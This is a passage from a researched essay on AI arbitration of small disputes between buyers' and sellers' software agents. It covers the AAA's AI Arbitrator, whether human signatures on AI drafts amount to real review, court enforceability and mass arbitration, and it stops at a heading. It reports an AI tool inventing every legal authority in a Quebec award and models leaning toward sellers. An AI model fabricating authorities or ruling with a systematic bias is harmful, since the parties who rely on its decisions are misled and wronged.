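The brokers' case shows why an official list of arbitrators isn't enough. The list there was drawn at random, and firms still did better because they knew whom to choose from it. A company free to choose among ChatGPT 5.5 and the two versions of Claude would pick ChatGPT, and customers would win 3% of cases. If a computer picked one of the three at random for each case after the dispute had arisen, customers would win about 7% on average. Random selection removes the company's advantage, but it makes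 the result of a close case partly a matter of luck.

Ast and colleagues would rather use several models at once, expecting their leanings to average out, but a panel that decides by majority vote takes on the lean of most of its members. If those three models had voted together on Lemon's disputes, customers would have won between four and seven of the 99, depending on which cases ChatGPT decided in their favor. The two stricter models would often have outvoted Opus 4.7. This problem is separate from the mistakes that models share, and it leaves whoever picks the members with a great deal of power.

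The right to object is the weakest of the safeguards for someone like Ana. Before she could argue about the file, she would have to learn that the model tends to favor sellers and prove it, all over $40. Her agent's provider is better placed because it may see thousands of disputes. Like Ben, it can keep records on each model, and it can program its agents to refuse any deal whose terms name a judge that usually rules against buyers. Ben would then have to change the judge or lose the sale.

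## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, open since November 2025, drafts decisions for construction disputes. To guard against the AI's mistakes, a human arbitrator can change each draft and must sign the ruling before it binds anyone. The association is a non-profit that charges for its services and handles more than half a million cases a year. So far it offers the AI only for disputes between two parties that can be settled from documents alone, such as who should pay when steel arrives late. In The Verge's February 2026 interview *The surprising case for AI judges*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's chief executive, said it wasn't ready to have AI agents evaluate live testimony.

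### From filing to award

Suppose a builder wants $20,000 from a supplier whose steel beams came late. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the builder files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The supplier has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the supplier refuses, the builder gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract requires it.

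If the supplier agrees, the builder sends in arguments and evidence, the supplier answers, and the builder replies, with 10 business days for each step. The AI then summarises both sides' claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties can correct the summaries. McCormack told The Verge that about 20 AI agents share the work and keep revising the summaries until the parties are satisfied. Courts don't check their summaries with the parties in this way, and as chief justice of Michigan, McCormack saw many appeals in which the lower court had skipped one of the issues.

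The AI also picks the human arbitrator, and the association replaces that person if a party objects because of bias or a similar reason. The American Arbitration Association's web page about the service, *AI Arbitrator*, lists nine arbitrators on the panel. The arbitrator edits the AI's list of key issues and comments on its analysis of them. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons, which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback.

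An award can be for any sum, so a case like Ana's could end with an award of $4.80. The award can also make the loser repay the fee. There is no appeal within the process, and after signing the award, the arbitrator can correct only clerical and arithmetic errors. The rules provide no escrow, so a winner whose opponent won't pay has to ask a court to enforce the award.

### The forecasts and the first year

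According to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), the association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and construction lawyers and arbitrators commented on each stage.

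Such comments can improve a draft, but they don't show how often the AI reaches the result a good arbitrator would. McCormack said that the association had run many simulations on past cases and that John Choi, a law professor, had compared the system with human arbitrators. McCormack called the results of that comparison "excellent" but gave no figures. A fair test would need to exclude the 1,500 training awards, since a system can do well on cases it has already learned. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration*, a post for Georgetown Law, that training on old awards can also pass on the biases of the arbitrators who wrote them.

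On its page, the association promises a ruling 20–25% faster and 35–45% cheaper. Commentators at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) projected savings of 20–35% in time and 30–50% in cost. *International Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, gives another forecast from the association, that a small documents-only case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75. That time saving of 40–50% is about twice what the association promises on its page.

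Under the timetable in the rules, 45 days seems optimistic. If both sides use all their time, the steps take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the feedback stage. A counterclaim can add two more weeks. The AI can speed up only the arbitrator's work, so a case can finish in 30 days only if the parties file early.

It is also unclear which costs the 35–45% saving covers. If it refers to the $2,500 fee, the fee for an ordinary case would be about $3,850 to $4,550. Lawyers' bills are extra and may not fall much, because the parties still have to argue the case in writing.

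The page attributes its figures to "early results", which probably come from trials. The service had one case in February and had issued no award by March, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Lawyers were excited about the tool, but many were reluctant to be the first to use it, Simson reported that month in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026).

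Quinn Emanuel partly blames the rule that both sides must consent. Once a dispute has begun, one side often gains from delay, and McCormack concedes that some people like to hold on to their money. Consent is easier to get in the original contract, but few, if any, contracts named the service when it opened. Agents could get consent early more reliably than builders do, by agreeing on an arbiter and a price in the same exchange.

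The association also promised to add other industries and larger claims in 2026. In May the law firm Dechert wrote in *Arbitration* (2026) that other kinds of dispute would follow later in the year, but that the association hadn't said which. Meanwhile the association launched a simulator that gives one party a non-binding AI ruling based on that party's account of a case, and Dechert expected it to cover commercial disputes from June. By early December the association's page still offered the AI Arbitrator itself only for construction, and there was no public sign of a first award.

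The association is still trying to win over the profession. Its September survey, *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it much more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, as the title says, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. McCormack, who led the project, was due to leave on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

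### What a signature is worth

The association says on its web page that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under its rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The parties never see that draft or the AI's analysis of the key issues, so nobody outside the process can tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or signed it with little review.

The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a May 2026 essay on its site, addresses the charge that arbitrators will "rubber-stamp" the drafts. It predicts that they will be extra vigilant because they know they are part of an important experiment. That may be true of nine arbitrators on their first few cases, but it is a poor guide to how carefully someone will read the thousandth draft. Gorer expects the opposite, citing automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation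 even when it is wrong. Neither the essay nor Gorer gives any figures.

There is little direct evidence. The association has not published how often its arbitrators change a draft, and there have been too few cases for the figure to be meaningful. The closest experiment is the one in which misleading tactics in AI debates swayed human readers. A draft award may be more persuasive than a debate because it gives reasons for only one result, with no opponent to answer them.

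Two disputes show how hard it is to check afterwards how far an arbitrator relied on AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes a case against the games company Valve, in which a claimant accused one of the association's arbitrators of using ChatGPT to reach a decision. A federal court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without determining whether the accusation was true. A Canadian decision set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would notice such reliance if the award contained no obvious errors, such as invented citations.

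Counting changes wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the AI's draft is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer can correct some of those and can also spoil some of the 900 good drafts:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Good drafts spoiled | Drafts changed | Wrong awards left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs almost everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Careful | 60 | 18 | 78 | 58 |
| Changes drafts too readily | 60 | 90 | 150 | 130 |

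The reviewer who changes the most drafts leaves more mistakes than the AI made alone. When 10% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer helps only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong draft as to spoil a good one. The association could measure both likelihoods by planting errors in some drafts of old cases, leaving the others unchanged, and recording what its arbitrators do with each.

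### Four dollars' worth of attention

The $2,500 fee is more than 60 times the $40 Ana paid for her file, so the service as it stands is useless to her. A cheaper version would have to cut the arbitrator's time. Stone's AI panel would charge her $4, which would buy 29 seconds of an arbitrator's time at a plausible rate of $500 an hour. Even $40 would buy less than five minutes.

The fee would cover eight minutes of work by a clerk paid $30 an hour, if none of it went on anything else. Reading a 300-word argument from each side would take about two and a half minutes, leaving between five and six seconds to check each of the 60 disputed records. That is enough time to look at a row in a table but not to find out when a company moved. eBay's staff decided claims of this size, but eBay paid the staff out of its other income.

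Arbitrators in larger cases may feel similar pressure. The fee is flat, so if the arbitrator gets a fixed share of it, extra hours spent rewriting a bad draft are unpaid. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* gives the goal as ten times the present caseload capacity. If the same arbitrators worked the same hours, one who now spends eight hours on a case would have 48 minutes. The AI would already have summarised the file, but summarising is also how an arbitrator gets to know the file well enough to disagree with a draft.

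This pressure weakens the parties' corrections less than it weakens the signature. Ana's agent could check almost instantly, for almost no money, whether the AI had recorded that 60 records were out of date and that she paid for "current" ones, but it couldn't check whether the AI had understood "current" as the trade does.

### Checking a sample, or only the appeals

An arbiter could let most AI rulings stand and have people review only a few. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 disputes of $40 each, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour needs 20 minutes to decide one properly. Reviewing them all would cost $200,000, half of the total in dispute. Reviewing 400 picked at random would cost $8,000, or 80 cents for each of the 10,000 disputes.

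With only 400 cases, the reviewers could rule on each file before seeing the AI's decision, so its draft would not influence them. If they found that the AI had ruled wrongly in 40, the true error rate for all 10,000 would very probably be between 7% and 13%. If 30 of those 40 errors had gone against buyers, that would strongly suggest that the AI favoured sellers, as long as the reviewers were not biased themselves. Reviewers who hurriedly signed every draft would not learn how often the AI was wrong or which side its errors favoured.

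But reviewing a sample does little for the people in the other cases. At an error rate of 10%, 960 of the 1,000 wrong rulings would go unread. Random checks are also a weak deterrent. If reviewers catch a seller's trick in one case out of 25, the seller wins $40 in each of the other 24, so the penalty has to exceed $960 to make the trick unprofitable.

Gorer worries about a two-tier system in which people deliberate over large disputes and AI handles small ones. McCormack answers such complaints by asking what the alternative is, since many small disputes now get no decision. That is a good answer for Ana, who wouldn't pay any human to hear her case, but it is less convincing for a $5,000 claim, where the parties could afford to have a person read the file.

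The other option is to call in a person only when the loser appeals. Losers know their own cases, so they should find mistakes that a random sample would miss, and people would review only the cases that somebody cares about. But few people appeal over small sums. Hardly anyone appealed against the verdicts of Taobao's jury, though its rules may have discouraged appeals.

Repeat players, such as sellers, are likely to file most of the appeals. Suppose the 1,000 wrong rulings fall equally on buyers and sellers, and the reviewer corrects every mistake that reaches an appeal. If sellers appeal against 60% of the mistakes that hurt them and buyers against 5%, then 200 wrong rulings against sellers remain and 475 against buyers. Appeals would have reduced the total by about a third, but the outcomes would now favour sellers. Agents like Ana's could remove much of this difference by appealing whenever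 the chance of winning justified it, provided the fee was small and the arbiter refunded it to winners.

A person could also review the cases that look doubtful, such as those where the AI's ruling changes when the order of the two sides' arguments is reversed. In the simulation of Taobao's jury, sending the closest cases to experienced jurors cut the effect of bias by 41% to 71%. Reviewing only doubtful cases would miss any mistake the AI makes confidently, such as misreading "current" the same way every time. Reviewing a random sample is the best way to find those mistakes, so an arbiter for small disputes needs both kinds of review, and an appeal for anyone who still objects.

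The arbiter shouldn't draw the sample itself. The American Arbitration Association earns a fee from each claim, and companies choose which provider to name in their contracts, so it could lose business if it announced that its AI had got 10% of cases wrong. McCormack told The Verge that a non-profit has no owners looking for profits and has to satisfy both sides. But consumers suing the association in Arizona accuse it of monopolising consumer arbitration. Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports that the association has asked the court to dismiss the claim.

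The association also has a reason to want a human in every case, because it supplies the arbitrators. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, it says it expects the extra cases to bring its arbitrators more work. If an outside auditor drew the sample of cases, had other arbitrators decide them without seeing the AI's rulings, and published the results, customers could judge whether the human arbitrator's signature was worth paying for.

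## Whether a court would enforce the decision

Having a person sign an AI's draft helps catch mistakes and gives a court something to recognise as an award, which is an arbitrator's written decision. If there is no escrow to pay out, the winner has to take the award to a court, which can seize the loser's money or goods.

### Escrow or an award

For a $40 file, escrow is clearly better because Ana doesn't have to sue. But an escrow can pay out only what is in it. Suppose Ana had posted a $1.50 brochure to each of the 500 firms, and 60 went to the wrong address. She would have lost $90, more than twice the price of the file, and the escrow couldn't cover that loss.

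Escrow also makes mistakes hard to undo. In the April test of ERC-8183, the contract would not accept a corrected ruling after the evaluator made a mistake. If the money had been real, the rejected seller would have had to persuade the buyer to pay anyway, or identify the buyer and sue. *The Conundrum of Enforceability of Blockchain Arbitration* raises the possibility that automatic transfers could become almost impossible to reverse, though only in an economy that ran mostly on smart contracts. Fraud is even harder to undo, because a bribe or a forged delivery record may be discovered only after the money has passed through several wallets.

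The winner can enforce an award against everything the loser owns. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty that most countries have joined, courts enforce awards made in other member countries without deciding the case again. They can refuse only on a short list of grounds, for example that a party had no chance to present its case. That suits firms trading across borders but is excessive for Ana.

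In the US, the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) makes arbitration agreements and awards enforceable. But it doesn't by itself let a federal court hear the case, as LexisNexis explains in *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). Unless the case depends on federal law, the two sides must come from different states and have more than $75,000 at stake. Ana's $40 award against Ben is far below that amount. She could go to a state court, but the filing fee may be more than $40.

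The legal status of a ruling matters even after an escrow has paid out. Suppose an evaluator wrongly refuses Ben his $40. If the ruling counts as arbitration, he can only ask a court to annul it, and courts don't normally annul an award just because it is wrong. If it doesn't, he can sue Ana for the price as though nobody had ruled, unless their contract says otherwise. Making rulings enforceable therefore protects bad ones too, so it becomes more important that both sides really agreed to the arbiter.

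### The Legal Context Protocol

Before enforcing an award, a court wants proof that the parties agreed to arbitrate. Two agents may leave only a payment, without the emails and signed copies that people leave. On 24 June 2026 the American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard meant to supply the missing record. Its founding contributors include Google, IBM, Circle and the retailer Wayfair.

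To use it, Ben puts a small file at a fixed place on his website, so that any agent knows where to look. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, published before the launch, requires only that the file link to his terms in a form agents can download. Ben can also add a hash of the terms and a requirement that buyers accept them explicitly. He can name the rules for disputes, the jurisdiction and a contact, and include a hash of the arbitration clause. He can also link to an arbitration provider's catalogue, from which agents can put together their own clause.

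Before paying, Ana's agent downloads the terms, computes their hash and compares it with the one Ben quoted. If they match and the agent accepts, the hash goes into the payment record and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If a dispute arises a year later, either side can recompute the hash to show which text applied, without relying on the other's records. This would settle Ana and Ben's dispute if the terms defined "current", but otherwise it would only confirm that the definition was missing.

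The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". It supplies evidence for whoever has to decide whether the agreement is enforceable. The standard requires only the link, so Ben can follow it without naming an arbiter or asking anyone to accept one. If he does name one, he has chosen who will decide disputes, unless the two agents negotiate a different clause.

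An earlier draft, Agent Legal Context, allowed sellers to go further. They could set a threshold below which disputes would be decided automatically, by rules fixed in advance, as long as the terms disclosed this. Larger disputes needed a route to a human-run process, such as the American Arbitration Association's. With a threshold of $1,000, which the draft gives as an example, Ben could have written the rules that decided Ana's case. The association also stands to gain from the standard, which makes it easy for agents to find a provider's catalogue.

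The Legal Context Protocol's designers don't expect much arbitration over small trades. For many low-value payments, its *Level 4* suggests that a trusted program should compare the promise with the delivery before or around settlement, because a dispute afterwards would cost too much. It suggests escrow for larger commitments.

It is less clear when a person has to approve a deal. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until someone signs off, but the association says the protocol never slows or blocks a deal. Both could be right if the agent's own software reads the published terms and then halts the purchase. Ana's agent provider would then decide which purchases count as unfamiliar, unless it let her set the limit herself.

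### Two drafts for the dispute itself

The Legal Context Protocol leaves deciding disputes to others. Two internet drafts describe how to do that. Each comes from someone whose company would provide the service, and neither draft has official standing.

In Stone's ADRP, Ana signs an "arbitration mandate" when she sets up her agent. It names the pool of arbiters, the governing law (Stone's example is the FAA with Delaware as the legal home), the fees and what happens if a panel misses its deadline. A hash of it goes into the agent's credentials, and without it the agent can't make deals that are open to dispute. A new mandate doesn't affect deals already under way. The signed mandate is better evidence of consent than a clause that only her agent has read. However, every mandate names the pool that SwarmSync compiles, so Ana's only choice is whether to join.

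Stone limits this version to business deals within the US, and forbids anyone who runs it to claim it guarantees that a court will compel arbitration. A worked example in the draft shows why enforceability should worry sellers. An agent told to book a hotel in "Portland" books a $250 room in Maine when its principal meant Oregon. The panel gives the buyer $175 and the seller $75, and the buyer loses half of the $25 fee. The hotel had supplied what the order asked for, so a court might well have let it keep the full price. But if the panel's ruling is a valid award, a court would not normally reopen the case.

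*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) focuses on the messages that agents and a dispute service exchange. The draft protocol (ADP) comes from a company called Consulate and was due to lapse in April 2026 unless renewed. One agent files a claim, the other answers, both send evidence and a panel decides. If the other side doesn't answer, the service can rule by default. Each step goes into a chain of hashes, so nobody can change the record undetected. The award comes in a version for software and a signed PDF that a person can give to a judge.

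ADP doesn't specify whether a dispute goes to arbitration, mediation or expert determination, in which a specialist settles a technical question. It allows human and AI judges, and its sample award comes from two AIs and a person. Kotecha promises "legally enforceable outcomes" and cites a "Federal Dispute Act", which doesn't exist in the US. He or she presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act. The promise is also too broad, because in many countries an expert's determination is binding only as a contract.

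| | LCP | ADRP | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Where the terms are and which ones applied | The whole dispute, from complaint to payout | Messages, evidence and the form of the award |
| Who picks the arbiter | Whoever writes the terms, usually the seller | A random draw from SwarmSync's pool | Whatever the parties agreed |
| Sign of the principal's consent | Signed acceptance, optional | A mandate signed in advance | A reference to a dated agreement |
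| Filing fee | None set | 10% of the price, from $1 to $1,000 | None set |
| What makes the loser comply | Left to the parties | Escrow | A smart contract or a court |

### Did Ana agree to the arbiter?

Suppose Ana never signed a mandate, and her agent accepted Ben's arbitration clause without showing it to her. US law gives Ben a good argument that the clause binds her. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts made by software agents even if no person reviewed the terms. Ben can also argue that Ana chose to send an agent and that he had no way to see what she had told it.

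But courts also refuse to enforce a clause that a customer had no fair chance to notice. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that the loan marketplace LendingTree couldn't force users into arbitration because its websites' design prevented "mutual assent", as Law360's *9th Circ. Says Lending Co. Can't Arbitrate In Snowflake MDL* reports. This rule is hard to apply to AI agents. Bad design can't hide a clause from Ana's agent, which reads small grey print as easily as a headline, but Ana herself has seen even less than LendingTree's users did. The law normally treats what an agent learns on the job as known to its principal, which favours Ben. That rule suits human agents better, because they know when something is important enough to pass on.

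A better argument for Ana is that her agent lacked authority to accept this arbiter. Authority to buy a file normally covers the usual terms of such a sale, and a clause naming an established arbitration provider may count as usual. A clause that made Ana pay $2,500 to dispute $40, or appointed a model that Ben had tuned, would be easier to challenge. US states can't solve this by requiring principals to mention arbitration expressly. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a Kentucky rule of that kind for powers of attorney because the rule treated arbitration agreements worse than other contracts.

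Combining the two protocols would avoid much of this uncertainty. Ana could sign a list of arbiters she accepts and the highest fee she will pay. Her agent would compare the hash of Ben's arbitration clause with the hashes on her list, and ask her or reject the deal if it found no match. A hash identifies only the exact text, so changing a comma would prevent a match, but an arbitration provider could replace its AI model without changing the clause and still match. Most people would also accept the default list from their agent's provider, which would then choose the arbiter even in disputes about its own agent's mistakes.

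### An AI alone

The FAA dates from 1925 and doesn't require an arbitrator to be human. It tells courts to enforce what the parties agreed, so two firms whose contract clearly names an AI panel have a fair chance of an enforceable award. A court can annul an award for corruption or fraud, for an arbitrator's evident partiality, for misconduct such as refusing to hear evidence, or because the arbitrator exceeded the agreed powers. None of these grounds rules out an AI arbitrator. If Ben had chosen a model known to favour sellers, partiality would be the obvious ground for Ana to use.

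LaPaglia v. Valve could have tested how US courts treat AI in arbitration, although the arbitrator was a person. LaPaglia, who lost the arbitration, argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, because the contract promised a decision by "a neutral arbitrator". According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had spoken of using ChatGPT for writing and of wanting to finish before a trip. The award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. It also referred to facts about the games industry that, LaPaglia said, neither side had presented.

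Some of the evidence was weak. A law clerk had pasted a paragraph of the award into ChatGPT and asked whether AI had written it, and the response was yes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reports that the court dismissed the case in December 2025 because no more than $75,000 was at stake, which left the AI question open. LaPaglia's argument would fail if the contract named an AI as arbitrator, because the AI would be doing what the parties had asked.

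In France, by contrast, Légifrance's *Code de procédure civile, Article 1450* (2011) allows only a natural person with full legal rights to be an arbitrator. A company named in an arbitration clause can only organise the proceedings. An August 2026 decree reforming French arbitration rules allows electronic awards and asks arbitrators to fit the procedure to the complexity and stakes of the dispute, which should help small cases. But the overview of its 23 articles in the Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026* (2026) mentions no change to the human-arbitrator rule. That rule is in the part of the code on domestic arbitration, so its effect on an international award is less certain.

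The New York Convention doesn't define "arbitrator". It lets each country refuse to enforce an award that violates its public policy, so a court in Delaware might enforce an AI's award while a court in Lyon refuses. If Ana won and Ben's only bank account were in Lyon, she could still argue that he had promised in the contract to obey the AI, but she would need to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which arbitration was supposed to avoid.

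### An AI draft that a person signs

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award after concluding that the arbitrator had delegated decision-making power to AI, apparently the first time a court had annulled an award because of AI. A care provider in Quebec and the association representing it had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority cited in the award was invented, including three court decisions and a scholarly article, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court told the parties to appoint another arbitrator within 60 days.

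The arbitrator gave a different account to the journal Global Arbitration Review. He said he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he didn't check. If that is true, the AI decided nothing and the fault was carelessness. The court had inferred from the text of the award, in which the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, that he had delegated the decision. It added that minor use of AI, or a few wrong references, need not undo an award.

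The court's test was whether AI had assisted the decision or driven it. That test is awkward for the American Arbitration Association's service, in which the AI drafts the decision before the arbitrator does. The association's strongest defence is that its customers agree to an AI draft in advance, whereas the Quebec parties had expected the arbitrator they chose to do the reasoning. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the Quebec rule closely resembles a ground in the New York Convention, which lets a court refuse an award if the procedure wasn't the one the parties had agreed. Parties who agreed to an AI draft could hardly object to one on that ground.

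Consent might not be enough in France. Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award if a party proved that the arbitrator had merely signed what an AI had decided. A competent AI draft wouldn't contain invented cases, so the party would need other proof, such as logs showing that the arbitrator opened a long file for two minutes. This is a serious problem for an arbiter of small disputes, because a signature given after the 29 seconds of an arbitrator's time that Ana's $4 buys would be the easiest to attack.

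In September 2026, Quebec's courts adopted a similar limit for judges. Their guidelines let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks but not for legal reasoning, weighing evidence or deliberating (Saint-Arnaud, 2026, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). Arbitrators in Quebec would be unwise to ignore these guidelines, because the annulment relied on earlier national guidelines that were also written for judges.

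### Anonymous jurors

Kleros's jurors raise other problems. The New York Convention clearly covers an award only if the arbitration has a seat, the place whose law governs it, and a ruling by scattered jurors on a blockchain has none unless the contract names one. Wolters Kluwer's *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention* adds that a court might also refuse an award from pseudonymous jurors if the parties couldn't present their arguments. Kleros does accept evidence from both sides, which weakens that objection. It is harder to answer the objection that the parties can't challenge an anonymous juror who has money in the case. French domestic law would also require each juror to be a natural person, but nobody can check this, and some may be programs.

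Removing court review has put businesses off arbitration before. In 1985 Belgium stopped its courts from annulling awards between parties with no link to the country. Most businesses avoided arbitrating there because nothing protected them from a bad award, and Belgium repealed the law in 1998.

In Mexico, a court enforced a Kleros decision indirectly, through a human arbitrator's award. The arbitrator's instructions were to send the case to Kleros and incorporate its decision into his award, according to a passage quoted by the legal publication asialaw. The court enforced the award on 28 May 2021. Kleros' *How to Enforce Blockchain Dispute Resolution in Court?* says that the court first checked that neither the arbitration clause nor the proceedings broke any law.

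The Mexican arbitrator delegated the decision far more openly than the one in Quebec, yet the Mexican award stood. The most likely explanation is that the arbitration was set up to work that way. The case may carry little weight elsewhere, since one enforcement order doesn't settle the question even in Mexico. Wolters Kluwer writes that the arbitrator adopted the ruling without meaningful scrutiny, and describes a proposal for an arbitrator to check the fairness and substance of each ruling before signing. Those checks would make the award more likely to be enforced, but they would again require paying a person to read the file.

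### When the buyer is a consumer

Ana bought the file for her firm, but European law would have protected her much more if she had bought something for herself. Under a 1993 EU directive on unfair contract terms, a clause that forces a consumer into arbitration outside the ordinary legal rules may be unfair, and therefore not binding. Under a 2013 directive, an agreement made before a dispute can't bind a consumer to an out-of-court body if it removes the right to sue. So a consumer whose shopping agent accepted an arbiter could usually still go to court, even if the agent had read the terms.

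French courts can apply the protection before the arbitrators rule on their own powers. In September 2020 the country's highest civil court held that a judge may set aside an unfair arbitration clause in an international consumer contract, as the Paris mediation and arbitration centre CMAP (2025) explains. Consumers can still agree to arbitration once a dispute has arisen, when they know what they are giving up.

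The EU revised the 2013 directive in late 2025, but the old rules apply until September 2028, when member states must start applying the changes. Traders will then have to reply when an approved out-of-court body contacts them about a complaint, although the directive won't require them to take part. If such a body uses automated means to reach a decision, a party will be able to ask for a person to review it.

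The EU's AI Act doesn't ban AI arbiters, but it classes AI as high-risk if judges use it to interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies if out-of-court bodies use it in a similar way and the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. AI that only does narrow preparatory work, such as sorting documents, can be exempt from the high-risk class. It is unclear whether an AI that only releases money from an escrow is resolving a dispute under the Act.

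Argentina protects consumers' consent more simply. Since August 2025, its Resolution 893 has let private individuals and organisations that meet legal and technical requirements act as consumer ombudsmen. They hear complaints against companies that have opted in, and a ruling becomes binding if the consumer accepts it. Kleros says this gives its own rulings a force comparable to a court's, but it has an interest in saying so, and the government must still accept each ombudsman.

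This arrangement would suit agents well. A consumer's agent could file the complaint and send the evidence, and the consumer would only have to read the result and accept or refuse it. The company is at a disadvantage because it is bound by rulings it loses, while the consumer can reject a ruling and go to court. A company might still sign up to save on legal costs, as Kleros expects, but a company that wins most of its court cases would have little reason to.

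## Mass arbitration: what happens when claims become cheap to file

Ana's agent could write her complaint about the 60 stale records, attach the evidence and file it within seconds. Any other buyer's agent could do the same, even for a buyer who has no real grievance but would like a refund. Until now, the effort of complaining has kept many weak claims away from arbiters, along with many good ones.

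### When a claim is worth filing

Write *S* for the sum claimed and *F* for the filing fee, which the arbiter returns to a winner. Preparing the claim costs *c* in time and money, and *p* is the chance of winning. A claimant who wins gains *S* − *c*, and one who loses is out *F* + *c*. On average, filing pays if

*p* > (*F* + *c*) / (*S* + *F*)

The earlier thresholds for Stone's panels left out *c*, the value of the time a claimant spends on a claim. Suppose Ana has a $40 claim and pays a $1 fee that she gets back if she wins. If she spends $5 worth of her time on the claim, she needs about a 15% chance of winning to break even. If her agent does everything and *c* is close to zero, she needs only about 2.4%. Forty such claims, each with a one-in-40 chance, would bring in $40 on average and lose $39 in fees.

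| Filing fee | Threshold if preparing the claim costs $5 | Threshold if it costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 15% | 2% |
| $4 | 20% | 9% |
| $10 | 30% | 20% |
| $40 | 56% | 50% |

A fee of about $7 would bring the threshold back to 15%. eBay and card issuers charge the buyer nothing, so only *c* discourages weak claims there, and false chargebacks will be harder to deter as *c* falls.

### Five thousand couriers against DoorDash

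The closest precedent is American mass arbitration, in which a law firm files thousands of near-identical claims against one company. In 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled that states couldn't make companies accept class arbitration, where one case covers many people with the same complaint. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment, Inc* (2024), consumers' lawyers then saw no practical way for several years to bring small claims in large numbers. Some later succeeded by filing individual claims in bulk. A firm that writes a complaint once and reuses it for every client brings *c* close to zero, much as an AI model does.

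DoorDash, the food delivery company, required its couriers to take disputes to the American Arbitration Association individually. In August and September 2019, a law firm filed 6,250 demands for couriers who said DoorDash should have treated them as employees. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Abernathy v. DoorDash, Inc.*, the association's fees for each case were $300 for the courier and $1,900 for the company. The couriers paid over $1.2 million. DoorDash refused to pay its share, nearly $12 million, saying that the filings had "significant deficiencies", and the association closed the files.

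DoorDash couriers asked a court to make the company arbitrate their claims. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered it to begin arbitration with 5,010 of them. At $1,900 each, DoorDash's fees came to "nearly $10 million" (Bloomberg Law, *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront*, 2020). The company had wanted to wait for a class settlement in another court, which Alsup called "hypocrisy" because its contract barred couriers from class actions.

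Alsup turned away another 869 couriers because their lawyers hadn't shown that their clients had accepted the arbitration clause. No other check reduced the number of claims, and an agent that keeps a signed copy of all the terms it accepts would easily pass this one.

DoorDash had meanwhile looked for a different arbiter. In May 2019 its lawyers approached another arbitration body, CPR, about the cost of mass filings, and that autumn they commented on drafts of CPR's new rules for such cases. DoorDash then began asking couriers to accept CPR when they signed in for work, though it told the court they could opt out. Judge Alsup refused to keep the lawyers' emails with CPR secret because the public could use them to assess how impartial CPR was.

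### Amazon gives up its clause

After news reports that Alexa devices stored recordings of users, lawyers filed more than 75,000 arbitration demands against Amazon for Echo users in early 2020, according to Engadget's *Amazon makes it easier to sue after deluge of arbitration claims*. Amazon's policies made it liable for the filing fees, which came to tens of millions of dollars, according to lawyers quoted by *The Wall Street Journal* in an excerpt posted in Public Citizen's *Amazon eliminates arbitration clause after facing 75,000 arbitration demands by Echo users*. In 2021 Amazon dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue.

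The size of the bill depended on the number of claims and the company's promise to pay most of the cost of each, not on whether the couriers were employees or the recordings broke the law. That promise makes sense when a few customers complain, since hardly anyone would pay $1,900 to pursue a small claim. But it also means that a thousand bad claims put as much pressure on the company as a thousand good ones.

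### The test cases in Heckman

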